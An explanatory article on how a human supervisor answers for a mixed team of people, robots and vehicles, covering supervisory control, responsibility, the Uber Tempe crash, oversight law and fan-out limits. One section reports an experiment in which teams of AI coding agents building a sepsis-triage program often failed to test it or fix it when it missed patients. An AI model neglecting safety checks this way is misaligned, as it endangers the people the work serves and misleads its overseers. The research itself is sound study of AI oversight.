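# Supporting the human supervisor who answers for a mixed team of people, robots and vehicles

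## What a supervisor of people and machines has to answer for

The human supervisor of a mixed team directs people, robots and vehicles at the same time and answers for what they all do. The supervisor sets goals, watches the work and steps in when it goes wrong, but does not operate every machine by hand. Elements of such teams are already in use. *Optimizing Start Locations in Ergodic Search for Disaster Response* (2025) recounts how drone operators surveyed damage and supported rescuers during Hurricane Harvey in 2017. *Lessons from the Field* (2026) describes a German task force that brings ground and aerial robots to chemical accidents and collapsed buildings to support first responders.

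### One minute of a flood search

The example here is an invented team. A river has flooded a small town, and one supervisor in a command vehicle runs the search for people cut off by the water. Twelve searchers go on foot with radios. Six drones photograph roofs and gardens, three ground robots crawl through buildings too dangerous for people to enter, and two self-driving trucks carry boats, blankets and rescued people. The team has 23 agents, counting both people and machines. Planning software divides the town into sectors and keeps the drones spread across them.

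At 14:20 drone 4 loses contact over the east bank. Nobody can send it a command, so it follows the rule the supervisor set before launch and hovers for thirty seconds before flying back to the start. The planning software detects a gap in coverage and will move drone 5 into the empty sector in twenty seconds unless the supervisor presses stop.

Her attention is on a searcher who should have called in from the school ten minutes ago. He may be talking to a resident on a doorstep, his radio battery may be flat, or he may be in the water. She calls him twice and gets no answer.

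Truck 2 stops at a flooded underpass and will not move until the supervisor approves a new route. The truck's proposed route follows a lane that looks dry in an hour-old photograph. Two searchers are working along the lane, so she radios them to stand clear and then approves the route.

By 14:21 the truck is moving, drone 4 is on its way home and the searcher is still silent. Drone 5, which had the only camera near the school, left when its twenty seconds ran out during the second radio call.

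### Supervisory control

Engineers call this work supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) defines it as everything a person does in overseeing, through a computer, a complex and partly automatic process. The name comes from an analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed action and report back in summary. The manager needs to get involved less when the staff are more capable.

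Sheridan and Hennessy divide the work into five steps: planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning. The flood supervisor planned the sectors in the morning and instructed the machines by entering them. She monitors all day, intervenes when she reroutes a truck, and may learn by evening that an hour-old photograph is a poor guide to a lane beside a rising river. Monitoring and small adjustments take moments, interventions send her back to instructing less often, and learning changes the plan only slowly. In *Automation*, Sheridan adds diagnosis as a separate function between monitoring and intervening. The supervisor needs it when a searcher goes silent, because she can't choose a remedy until she knows whether his battery is flat or he is drowning.

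Sheridan and Hennessy write that a supervisor of such a system cannot be aware of every event at once, and might be unable to weigh everything relevant even with all the information available. Missing drone 5 while calling the searcher is therefore ordinary, and whoever sets up the arrangement should expect it. More capable vehicles add to the supervisor's load. Draper and van Breda, introducing the work of a NATO task group on uninhabited vehicles, point out that once vehicles make decisions outside the original plan, the operator has to judge quickly whether each decision is good and how it affects the rest of the mission.

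### In the loop and on the loop

The supervisor is *in the loop* for truck 2, which waits for her approval, and *on the loop* for drone 5, which acts unless she stops it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares these two positions to a gate and a switch. The test is whether the process still produces a decision when the person is removed. Without the supervisor, truck 2 would stay at the underpass, while drone 5 would still fly.

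Older scales of automation place the approval requirement and the veto window at adjacent levels, as though one were only slightly more automatic than the other. Baum and Laux hold that the person's role differs in kind between the two, and the flood example supports their view. When the supervisor is too busy to answer, the truck stops because she hasn't approved its action, and the drone goes ahead because she hasn't vetoed its action, though she has judged neither.

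One person can hold several such positions at once, even towards a single machine. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks its driver to confirm lane changes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to correct. The driver can influence the braking only beforehand, by adjusting its sensitivity. They call this anticipatory control and count it as a form of being on the loop. The flood trucks brake in the same way. Drone 4 is a less obvious case. Once the link had gone, the supervisor could influence the drone only through the rule she had chosen before launch.

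Some critics think the vocabulary cannot be fixed. *Humanwashing* (2026) objects that describing a human as in, on or next to the loop does little to specify who controls what. In engineering, a loop originally ran from sensor to controller to actuator and back. Decision systems have no such return path, and in everyday speech a person "in the loop" is merely well informed. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the phrase also combines three roles from different traditions: preventing harm, from aviation; authorising action, from autonomous weapons; and providing corrections that train the system, from machine learning. The flood supervisor has the first two roles, because she protects the searchers and signs off the trucks.

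The objection succeeds against the label but is weaker against Baum and Laux's test, which depends only on what would happen without the person. However, the test identifies only the person's position. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), which adopts their distinction, observes that approval given out of routine provides no oversight. Baum and Laux themselves say that real oversight requires the person to be ready and able to intervene effectively.

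*Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, describes two modes of the Patriot air-defence missile system. In one, the operator must approve a launch. In the other, the system launches unless the operator rejects it within about 15 seconds. Crews typically used the second mode. In March and April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. Operators nominally had a veto over those launches, but Cummings and colleagues judged 15 seconds too short to sort out the false targets that the radar was known to produce, or to check by other means whether an aircraft was friendly.

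### Four kinds of responsibility

Suppose the overdue searcher had slipped into a drainage channel behind the school, and a colleague found him at 14:45, badly chilled and with a broken leg. Drone 5 would have passed over him at 14:22 if it had stayed. Is the supervisor responsible?

The question of what a supervisor has to answer for has at least four meanings. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates them, building on the work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) draws the same distinctions for people who work with automated systems.

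*Role responsibility* consists of the duties that come with a person's position and that the person must account for. Even before anything went wrong, the supervisor had a duty to know where each searcher was and to act when one fell silent. The searcher had a duty to call in. The planning software had a task but no duty because, according to Porter and colleagues, a machine cannot owe anybody anything.

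*Causal responsibility* concerns how much a person's own choices influenced what happened. Porter and colleagues use a minimal version, in which something is a cause if it was a necessary element in a set of conditions that together sufficed for the result. Drone 5 left because drone 4 lost its link, because the software fills gaps in coverage, and because nobody pressed stop in time. If the supervisor had pressed stop in time, the drone would have stayed, so the omission was a cause of the delay. The faulty radio link and some engineer's choice of twenty seconds were also causes by this test, which does not rank them. Douer and Meyer treat causal responsibility as a matter of degree and propose a way to measure it numerically. Treating it this way is more useful for anyone setting up a team, because a supervisor whose choice settles the outcome is in a very different position from one who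 is a cause among a dozen.

*Legal liability* is exposure to punishment or to a claim for compensation. Under the law of negligence in common-law countries, the searcher would have to show that the supervisor owed him a duty of care, that she breached it, that the breach caused his injury and that the injury fell within the scope of the duty. The duty is easy to show, but it is much more doubtful that she breached it by missing a countdown while he was in trouble and she was trying to contact him. Any breach probably did not cause his broken leg, though it may have prolonged his time in cold water.

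*Moral responsibility* is about whether she can fairly be asked to justify what she did, and whether she deserves blame. Porter and colleagues require that she was a cause of the outcome, could practically have acted otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. To deserve blame, she must also have fallen short of a duty or a standard of care. She could have pressed stop, but if the screen showed her only a pair of sector numbers, she may not have known that the move would take away the only camera near the school. In that case, much of the fault lies with whoever designed the screen.

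These conditions build on one another. A person who did not help cause an outcome is neither morally responsible nor, in the framework, liable for it. Having a duty is not enough to establish either. Yet people are often blamed simply because they had the duty. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Porter and colleagues write that the safety driver had been negligent, but that she alone carried criminal liability despite well-documented engineering failures. She pleaded guilty, and Uber's self-driving division faced no charge. Researchers call a person in that position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact, or a "liability sink" when the burden is legal.

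### A full role and a shrinking influence

A recurring difficulty is that a supervisor's role responsibility can exceed her causal responsibility. An organisation can make her responsible for the entire search in her job description, and no piece of equipment reduces that duty. But automation reduces her influence over the search. When the software picked drone 5, she could reverse the choice but could not see the reasons for it. Distance reduces her influence further, because everything she knows about the east bank reaches her over a radio link. She has no influence over anything that happens faster than she can read.

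Douer and Meyer add two causes that would remain even if the machines were perfectly transparent. The supervisor may lack the authority her role demands, as she would if the trucks belonged to the county and only a county dispatcher could hold them back. Chance can also outweigh her choices. If a drone's camera spots a man in brown water one time in ten, keeping drone 5 at the school improves his chances only a little. Even formal authority may not help much. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an EU privacy authority, lists operators' real power to override a system among the things organisations wrongly take for granted. Operators hold back because they fear the consequences if the system turns out to have been right.

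Limited evidence supports keeping the role rather than dropping it as a fiction. Cummings and colleagues cite a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in which people flying a simulator who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer errors from relying on automation and performed better overall. But this is one simulator study, and its participants had the means to do better, so it is not evidence that accountability helps a person who lacks those means.

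Human direction can also improve a search. *Traversability-Aware Cooperative Path Planning for Human-UGV Casualty Evacuation* (2026) describes 16 search missions in the Subterranean Challenge, a robotics contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Robots whose operators set waypoints and priorities found more objects, travelled further and covered more ground than fully autonomous ones. But more intervention does not guarantee better results. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) describes a comparison of human-robot and fully autonomous teams by Robinson and colleagues. Operators sometimes helped by redirecting robots to cover the ground better or get through difficult terrain, but at other times they interfered needlessly or did harm. A supervisor therefore needs influence where her judgement is better than the machine's, and her duties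 should match that influence.

### What changes when people and machines share a team

Drone 4 and the late searcher both went silent, but the two silences mean different things. The drone normally reports every second, so a gap of five seconds is significant. The searcher talks when he has something to say and a hand free, so ten minutes of silence may not indicate a problem.

A human searcher also has judgement and duties of his own. If he left his route to carry a child out of a house, he would be doing his job despite departing from the plan. If a supervisor treated every such departure as a fault, searchers would soon stop reporting them. Rescue work already divides judgement among people. Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems*, describe incident commanders, field responders and robot operators who each decide within their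 own role and pass on short, structured messages. They warn that as a fleet of drones grows, small uncertainties can turn into conflicting priorities or confusion over who approved what.

Supervising people is harder when those people are themselves supervising machines. Cummings and colleagues note that such work is mostly mental, so an observer sees only typing and button presses, and may find it hard to tell whether the operator is struggling or the automation is failing. They describe a 1998 case in Australian airspace in which a controller and a supervisor both noticed, 90 minutes ahead, that two Boeing 737s were due to conflict, and marked it for later. Traffic then built up, and a third controller came to help. All three overlooked the conflict until the aircraft had come closer than the minimum separation, and the controllers learned of it from one of the aircraft.

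Robots send more reports than people do, but their condition is in some ways harder to judge. A tired searcher slows down, complains or asks for relief, while a robot may keep reporting normal progress in conditions its designers did not plan for. EDPS calls it a false assumption that automated systems will hand control to a person in unusual cases, because a system can register high uncertainty and still have no mechanism for passing on the decision. It also warns against assuming that a system will meet only the conditions its designers expected, citing a Tesla on Autopilot that failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky in 2016, with fatal results.

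A truck is heavy and fast enough that, in the wrong lane, it can kill one of the two searchers there before the supervisor has finished reading the alert, whereas a drone in the wrong sector wastes minutes. She can therefore do most to keep the trucks safe before they move, by deciding which lanes they may enter, how fast they may go, and how near they may come to people on foot.

### Why the supervisor needs automated support

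In *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams*, Wilkins, Lee and Berry (2003) give four reasons why nobody can run such a team unaided. They built a monitoring system at SRI International, a research institute, for a handful of cooperating robots and for army units of several hundred people, robots and vehicles.

The most obvious reason is the volume of data. If the eleven machines in the flood each report once a second, 660 messages reach the command vehicle every minute, not counting anything the searchers say. Plans are also too complex to follow by eye. Drone 5's orders did not mention the late searcher, but moving the drone affected him most. Some events also call for a response within a few seconds. Finally, robots are complicated and fail in different ways, each with its own recovery procedure. A drone without a link, a ground robot with a jammed track and a truck at an underpass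 need three kinds of expertise, and the supervisor may have none of them. Wilkins and colleagues add that all these problems get worse as the pace rises or the supervisor comes under stress.

Giving the supervisor more information is a poor way to solve these problems. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, according to Cummings and colleagues, operators faced hundreds of alarms in a short time, settled on wrong explanations and ignored some of the information that did not fit them. Sheridan and Hennessy called for giving the supervisor only the information a decision requires, in a form the supervisor can grasp, with warnings and possible courses of action.

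Wilkins and colleagues assumed throughout that humans were "ultimately responsible for team behavior". Because a person would make the final judgement, their software could work with incomplete reports and unreliable communications. It could warn of a suspected fault in the link and leave the person to allow for any missing information. In the flood, the supervisor would therefore have to work out what the lack of reports from drone 4 over the east bank means for a man who has not called in.

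## Assigning the supervisor's duties and the authority to carry them out

To match the flood supervisor's duties to her influence, whoever sets up the team has to go through its decisions one at a time, preferably before a flood, and ask whether the person who will answer for each decision could change its outcome.

### A procedure for matching duties to authority

1. List the decisions that can hurt someone. Include those that machines make, those that take effect because nobody objects, and those that somebody makes in advance by choosing a setting.
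2. Put one person's name against each decision. "Operations" is not a name.
3. Check that this person has the information to see a decision going wrong, the time to act, the skill to choose a remedy, the means to carry it out, and the authority to do so without asking anyone.
4. If any of these is missing, supply it or move the duty to somebody who has them all. If there is no such person, change the operation, for instance by slowing the trucks or keeping people out of their way.

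Decisions that nobody seems to make are the easiest to leave off the list. Drone 5's countdown involved two, the veto and the twenty-second setting. The list should include both and name who holds the veto and who accepted the setting.

A supervisor may have the means to intervene without the authority, such as a working stop button that standing orders forbid her to press without the county's permission. She may also have full permission but no button. The only convincing way to check that she has enough time is a rehearsal with her other duties running, because twenty seconds is plenty for a veto on a quiet morning but too little during a radio call.

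The table applies the procedure to the flood search. It starts from the usual arrangement, in which the supervisor answers for everything. In this example, the trucks belong to the county.

| Decision that can cause harm | What the supervisor lacks | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a truck down an unfamiliar lane | Information: her photograph is an hour old | The supervisor, once a searcher or drone has just looked at the lane |
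| Moving a drone to another sector | Time and information: twenty seconds and a pair of sector numbers | A drone coordinator with no radio duties, whose screen shows which searchers each drone can see |
| Starting a search for a silent searcher | Time, when several things go wrong at once | A deputy who keeps the check-in list and may redirect any searcher or drone |
| Braking for a person in the road | Time: the truck moves faster than she can react | A named engineer at the manufacturer for the brakes; the supervisor for the speed limit near people on foot |
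| Holding back a county truck | Authority: only the county dispatcher may do it | The supervisor, if the county signs over the authority for the day; otherwise the dispatcher |
| Sending a robot into a damaged building | Skill: she can't judge whether the floor will hold | A structural engineer on the team |

Each transfer creates further work. The coordinator and the deputy may both want drone 5, so someone has to decide beforehand that checking on a silent searcher takes priority over covering an empty sector. The supervisor must also make sure that the arrangement works and that the deputy is at the desk, a duty she can't hand on.

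### What effective oversight requires

The checks in step 3 are based on *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), which takes the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. A person can reliably reduce a risk only if she meets four conditions: causal power (some available action would avert the risk), epistemic access (she knows that the risk is coming and which action to take), self-control (she can decide on that action and carry it out) and fitting intentions (she wants to do so). The paper holds that her oversight is effective if and only if she meets all four. On its account, the first three together also make her morally responsible, so a supervisor who lacked the power or the knowledge to prevent a harm was neither effective nor responsible for it.

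Means and authority are part of causal power, while information and skill are part of epistemic access. Time affects both. A few seconds may be too short to understand a warning, and nobody can use an override that is available for only a split second. Sterz and colleagues class a broken stop button as a pseudo-option, along with actions that others in the workplace ignore by default when the overseer takes them.

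The supervisor's self-control and intentions need separate checks. Sterz and colleagues describe a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles in a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander, so oversight fails even though the controls work. Intentions can go wrong without malice, as when a county dispatcher can veto the trucks' actions but the county judges him by deliveries. Similarly, people who must file a report after each override may let a doubtful output stand. Whoever assigns a duty should therefore also ask whether the job lets a person stay alert and whether it penalises them for stepping in.

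The definition requires "sufficient" power and knowledge. Sterz and colleagues deliberately don't specify how much is sufficient because the amount needed varies by setting, so whoever sets up a team has to decide. The definition also describes a person's position, and someone in that position can still fail. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) instead judges oversight by whether harm becomes rarer and less severe, which depends on how detectable the errors are, whether the overseer can spot them, and how well the available interventions work. An organisation needs to check the four conditions before anyone goes into the water and also measure the reduction in harm, which it can do only afterwards.

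### The responsibility gap

Step 4 assumes that somebody, somewhere, can take each duty. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that for machines that learn there may be no such person. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she has control over it. She must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely among alternatives.
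2. With an ordinary machine, the manual sets out what the machine will do. An operator who follows the manual can predict the result and answers for it, and the manufacturer answers if the machine departs from the manual.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules while it works, so neither operator nor manufacturer can predict what it will do in a particular case.
4. For some of its actions, therefore, neither has enough control to be responsible.
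5. Society is not going to give up such machines, so there will be harms for which nobody can justly answer.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great expense. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own parameters since delivery. Matthias adds that a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so a mistake of this kind isn't a defect in the usual sense.

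The weak step is from 3 to 4. People can have a good deal of control over a kind of action without being able to predict each instance of it. Nobody can say when a truck that learns will mistake deep water for a puddle, but anyone can foresee that it eventually will, and can keep people out of its way. Matthias comes close to granting this in a footnote, where he allows that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling it without properly advertising the dangers. He sets this aside as a different point, but it is the main one for anyone assigning duties, because people do control the decision to sell or deploy a machine.

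Some philosophers deny the responsibility gap on other grounds. They argue that a machine has no right to act on its own account and acts on freedom borrowed from its user, who accepted responsibility before it acted. On this view, somebody always answers for what the machine does, even if that person could not have done anything about it. Taken alone, the view would make the flood supervisor responsible for every mistake the trucks make.

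A gap in one kind of responsibility need not mean a gap in the others. There may be nobody to blame for the stranded executive, but someone can still owe an explanation, and someone can still have the job of preventing a repeat.

Others place responsibility on the organisation, which chooses the machines, the staffing and the length of the countdown. It can also see patterns that no operator sees, since one person may meet a fault once while the organisation has a year's records from the whole fleet. This is a better answer to Matthias than any argument about the operator, because the people who make the organisation's choices have the control he finds missing, and he hardly considers them. But "the organisation" may turn out to be nobody in particular, so Step 2 requires a name even for policy decisions.

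### Meaningful human control

Philosophers have also tried to say what kind of control would keep the gap from opening. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where states broadly agreed on the need for it without agreeing on what it was. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, supplied a theory. They reject the idea that having a person present is enough, since the person's task might be to push a button by reflex when a light comes on. Their argument has four steps:

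1. People are responsible for actions over which they have "guidance control", a notion they take from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza. The process that produces the action must respond to reasons, and it must be the person's own.
2. When people act through a machine, the machine is part of that process.
3. The machine must therefore respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. This is the *tracking* condition.
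4. At least one person involved in designing or using it must be in a position to understand what it can do, and to understand that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. This is the *tracing* condition.

They hold that a system must meet both conditions to be under meaningful human control.

Tracking requires more than good performance. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies very successfully, but did so by detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. The flood team's planning software has a similar flaw. It responds to gaps in coverage, but everybody in the command vehicle cares about finding people. The two aims usually call for the same action, but they didn't when drone 5 left the school, even though the software was working exactly as its designers intended.

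Tracing allows responsibility for an outcome to be assigned to an earlier choice or to another person. A drunk driver is responsible for a crash he was in no state to prevent, because he chose to drink. A pilot has a duty to check before take-off that the aircraft will let him do what he ought to do. If he could have checked and didn't, he may be responsible for being unable to do it later. If he did all he could and the designers had misunderstood their own system, responsibility passes to them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that designers must make such a check reasonably easy. Before accepting the job, the flood supervisor ought to ask what happens to a drone during a long radio call, and the supplier ought to be able to tell her.

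The theory doesn't settle whose reasons the system should track, and under it a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals. Tracing needs only one person, so an engineer three hundred miles away who fully understood the software would satisfy it even if the supervisor in the command vehicle understood nothing. That may be enough to locate responsibility after an accident, but it wouldn't have helped the searcher, which is why the procedure includes separate questions about each decision.

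### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) introduced the term for operators who take more of the blame than their share of the control justifies. Designers, managers and regulators also control a complex automated system, but after an accident people focus on the operators because they were closest to it, and the technology's reputation survives.

Her chief example is the Three Mile Island accident. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed it mainly on human error. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling-water level in the steam generator, so the operators inferred it, wrongly, from a different tank that stayed full. Plant managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident and had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

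Elish writes that the operators' actions led to the accident and made it worse, but she argues that they also took blame that belonged to others. Her claim is hard to test because she offers no measure of how much blame would have been fair.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at 45 miles an hour. One person, Rafaela Vasquez, supervised this one car and sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. Investigators later reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in detail.

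According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and ignored her previous positions each time the label changed. It also was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, so it never predicted her path. It detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to then delay hard braking for one second, in case the alarm was false and to let the operator take over. By the end of that second, braking could no longer prevent the crash, and the system was designed not to use emergency braking only to make a crash less severe. Vasquez looked up about a second before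 impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

Vasquez does well on the checks in step 3. She had a clear view of Herzberg, and she had a steering wheel, a brake pedal and the authority to use them. She had three weeks' training and had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to start reacting in time to prevent the crash. She therefore didn't need to respond instantly, though *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a commentary from the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether anyone can reasonably be expected to do so in such a situation.

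She was not paying enough attention. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, once for 26.5 seconds straight, and a television show was streaming on her account the whole time. According to Newsday (2023), her lawyers disputed part of this, saying she was looking at a work messaging program on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the car because she was distracted by her phone. It also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, and attributed all of these to an inadequate safety culture. About five months earlier, Uber had gone from two people in each car to one, partly so that it could run more cars. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. When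 Uber examined some between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, because the radars might interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and cut the impact speed below 10 miles an hour in the rest.

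There is no responsibility gap here. Nobody could have predicted how the software would label Herzberg, but Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators they had encountered people crossing mid-block. Tracking failed because the car did not respond to a fact that mattered to everyone. Tracing leads quickly to people who knew, or could easily have found out, that the software couldn't handle such crossings and that operators were looking at their phones.

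It is harder to say whether Vasquez was a moral crumple zone. The NTSB regards her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. It says that humans are "very poor" at watching automation for failures and that they get worse as the failures get rarer. If so, Uber gave her a duty that people predictably fail to perform, and then removed the colleague who might have noticed her distraction. But watching a television show is different from letting her mind wander, and she knew the rule against it. She was at fault and had real control over the last few seconds, but not over the braking design, the staffing or the cameras, which nobody had to answer for in court.

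In March 2019 a county prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part, as Wamsley reported in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*, so no criminal court considered the company's conduct. Uber also settled with Herzberg's family, according to Meyer (2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer told the court that a crash was bound to happen eventually with only one person in the car. According to Newsday, the prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only".

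The NTSB does not assign fault, and the law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages, so its finding is not a verdict either. Its account of the changes Uber made after the fatal crash, which amount to step 4, is more useful to anyone setting up a team. Uber put a second person back in the car and installed a camera that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift and left the Volvo's emergency braking on.

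### Where the law puts the duty

Legislators have divided duties between the individual and the organisation in different ways.

In the United States, the rules for small civil drones, known as Part 107, require every flight to have a remote pilot in command, who is directly responsible for it and has the final say over it. The rules also bar one person from flying several drones at once without a waiver. This keeps duty and authority together but limits scale, so the flood supervisor couldn't pilot six drones under the ordinary rule. In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration proposed a separate Part 108 for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. It would make the operating organisation responsible and require it to appoint an operations supervisor and use flight coordinators to watch over largely automated flights. Part 107 remains in force in December 2026.

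Germany's Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas since July 2021. It divides the duties among a *technical supervisor*, the vehicle's keeper and the manufacturer. The technical supervisor, who must be a natural person, can switch the vehicle off from outside and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The vehicle must be able to reach a safe state by itself, so nobody depends on the supervisor for an emergency stop at speed. The keeper must maintain the vehicle and make sure that someone carries out the supervisor's duties, and the manufacturer has duties for the design. This model is the closest of the four to the table above, and it provides for exactly the situation of Truck 2, which is waiting at the underpass with a proposed route.

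An International Maritime Organization working group on autonomous ships agreed in 2023 that a human master should be responsible for a ship whatever its degree of autonomy. The master need not always be on board but must have the means to intervene. The organisation scheduled a voluntary code for adoption in May 2026 and a binding one to take effect in January 2032, so no binding code is in force in December 2026. Keeping the familiar office of master means everybody knows whom to ask. But a master ashore who holds the title and has only a screen and a slow link could become a moral crumple zone, blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

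Sterz and colleagues explain that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, which is close to step 3.

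The duties for high-risk systems do not bind anyone yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed sensitive areas and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products. The Act leaves most requirements for road vehicles and certified aircraft to separate legislation. In the flood search, Article 14 would more likely apply to software that dispatches rescuers than to the trucks.

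### When everybody could act and nobody does

The Tempe car had too few people watching it, but a large team can also fail to act on a problem because each member sees it and assumes it is someone else's responsibility. Psychologists have called this *diffusion of responsibility* since Darley and Latané's experiments on bystanders in the 1960s. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for it among software agents, where a researcher can run the same team dozens of times.

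In their main task the agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient, but no program could meet both. Either one agent did all the work, or a project manager divided it among eight coders running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The difference was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for two less capable models.

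The agents' transcripts suggested why. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data or to notice that it was missing patients, and those that did notice were less likely to try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents. The explanation fits less well on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

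In the sepsis program, having agents review each other's work did little to close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole program also did little. Naming one coder as safety lead, with the power to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by about 26 points over the ordinary team. A written statement of the safety requirements raised it by about 15 points. Combining the two raised it by about 32 points and was the most reliable remedy across models.

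The lead received a duty and the authority to act on it in the same instruction, so the experiment can't show what the title alone would have done, though one of the failed arrangements offers a hint. In that arrangement, coders had to pass safety concerns to the project manager, who could read the shared files but not edit them. Srinivasan and colleagues did not isolate the effect of this restriction, but the failure is what one would expect when someone is given a duty without the means to carry it out.

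The same mechanism is plausible in a flood. A searcher who sees water rising in the next sector may well assume that the team there has reported it. But the sizes of the effects don't transfer. All the agents in the experiment came from one company's family of models, worked on files that everyone could open, and had time to run the program again after a fix. A human safety lead gets tired, can't see most of the team, and can't undo a truck's turn into the wrong lane. People also have duties from their profession and from the law. Telling every searcher to watch out for everyone may therefore work better than it did with the coding agents, though the experiment gives no evidence either way.

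Adding people doesn't always dilute responsibility. The NTSB saw Uber's second operator as a safeguard, partly because a colleague in the next seat reminds the driver what the job is. The two operators had distinct tasks, whereas the coders all had the same general instruction to care about safety. The flood team could also separate its tasks by naming a safety officer who runs no part of the search, knows what each machine will do if it gets no reply, and may stop any agent without first asking the supervisor.

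## Working out how many agents one supervisor can handle

Once a drone coordinator and a deputy have taken over some of the flood supervisor's duties, somebody has to decide how many machines each person can look after. Robotics researchers have a formula that gives an upper limit, but it is harder to find out how far below that limit a real team has to stay.

### The fan-out formula

*Neglect time* (NT) is how long a machine works acceptably without attention. *Interaction time* (IT) is how long the supervisor needs to bring it back to acceptable work. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich use neglect time to measure a robot's autonomy. They also measure how much of a person's attention the robot takes, and from that they derive the *fan-out*, the number of machines one supervisor can keep working acceptably.

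Suppose that a flood drone searches well for 120 seconds before it needs a new instruction, and that giving the instruction takes 20 seconds. Each drone then has a cycle of 140 seconds and occupies the supervisor for 20 of them, or a seventh of her time. She has time for seven drones:

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1 = 120/20 + 1 = 7

While she instructs one drone, the other six fly on their own. Instructing those six takes her 120 seconds, and by then the drone she started with needs her again. A better drone that doubled the neglect time to 240 seconds would raise the fan-out to 13, and so would a better screen that halved the interaction time to 10 seconds.

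The machines in a mixed team have different neglect times (NT) and interaction times (IT), so the total demand on the supervisor is the sum of the share of attention each machine takes, IT / (NT + IT). The figures below for the flood team are invented.

| Machines | Neglect time | Interaction time | Share of attention, each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 drones | 120 s | 20 s | 14% | 86% |
| 3 ground robots | 90 s | 30 s | 25% | 75% |
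| 2 trucks | 570 s | 30 s | 5% | 10% |

The total is 171%, so the machines alone need at least two people.

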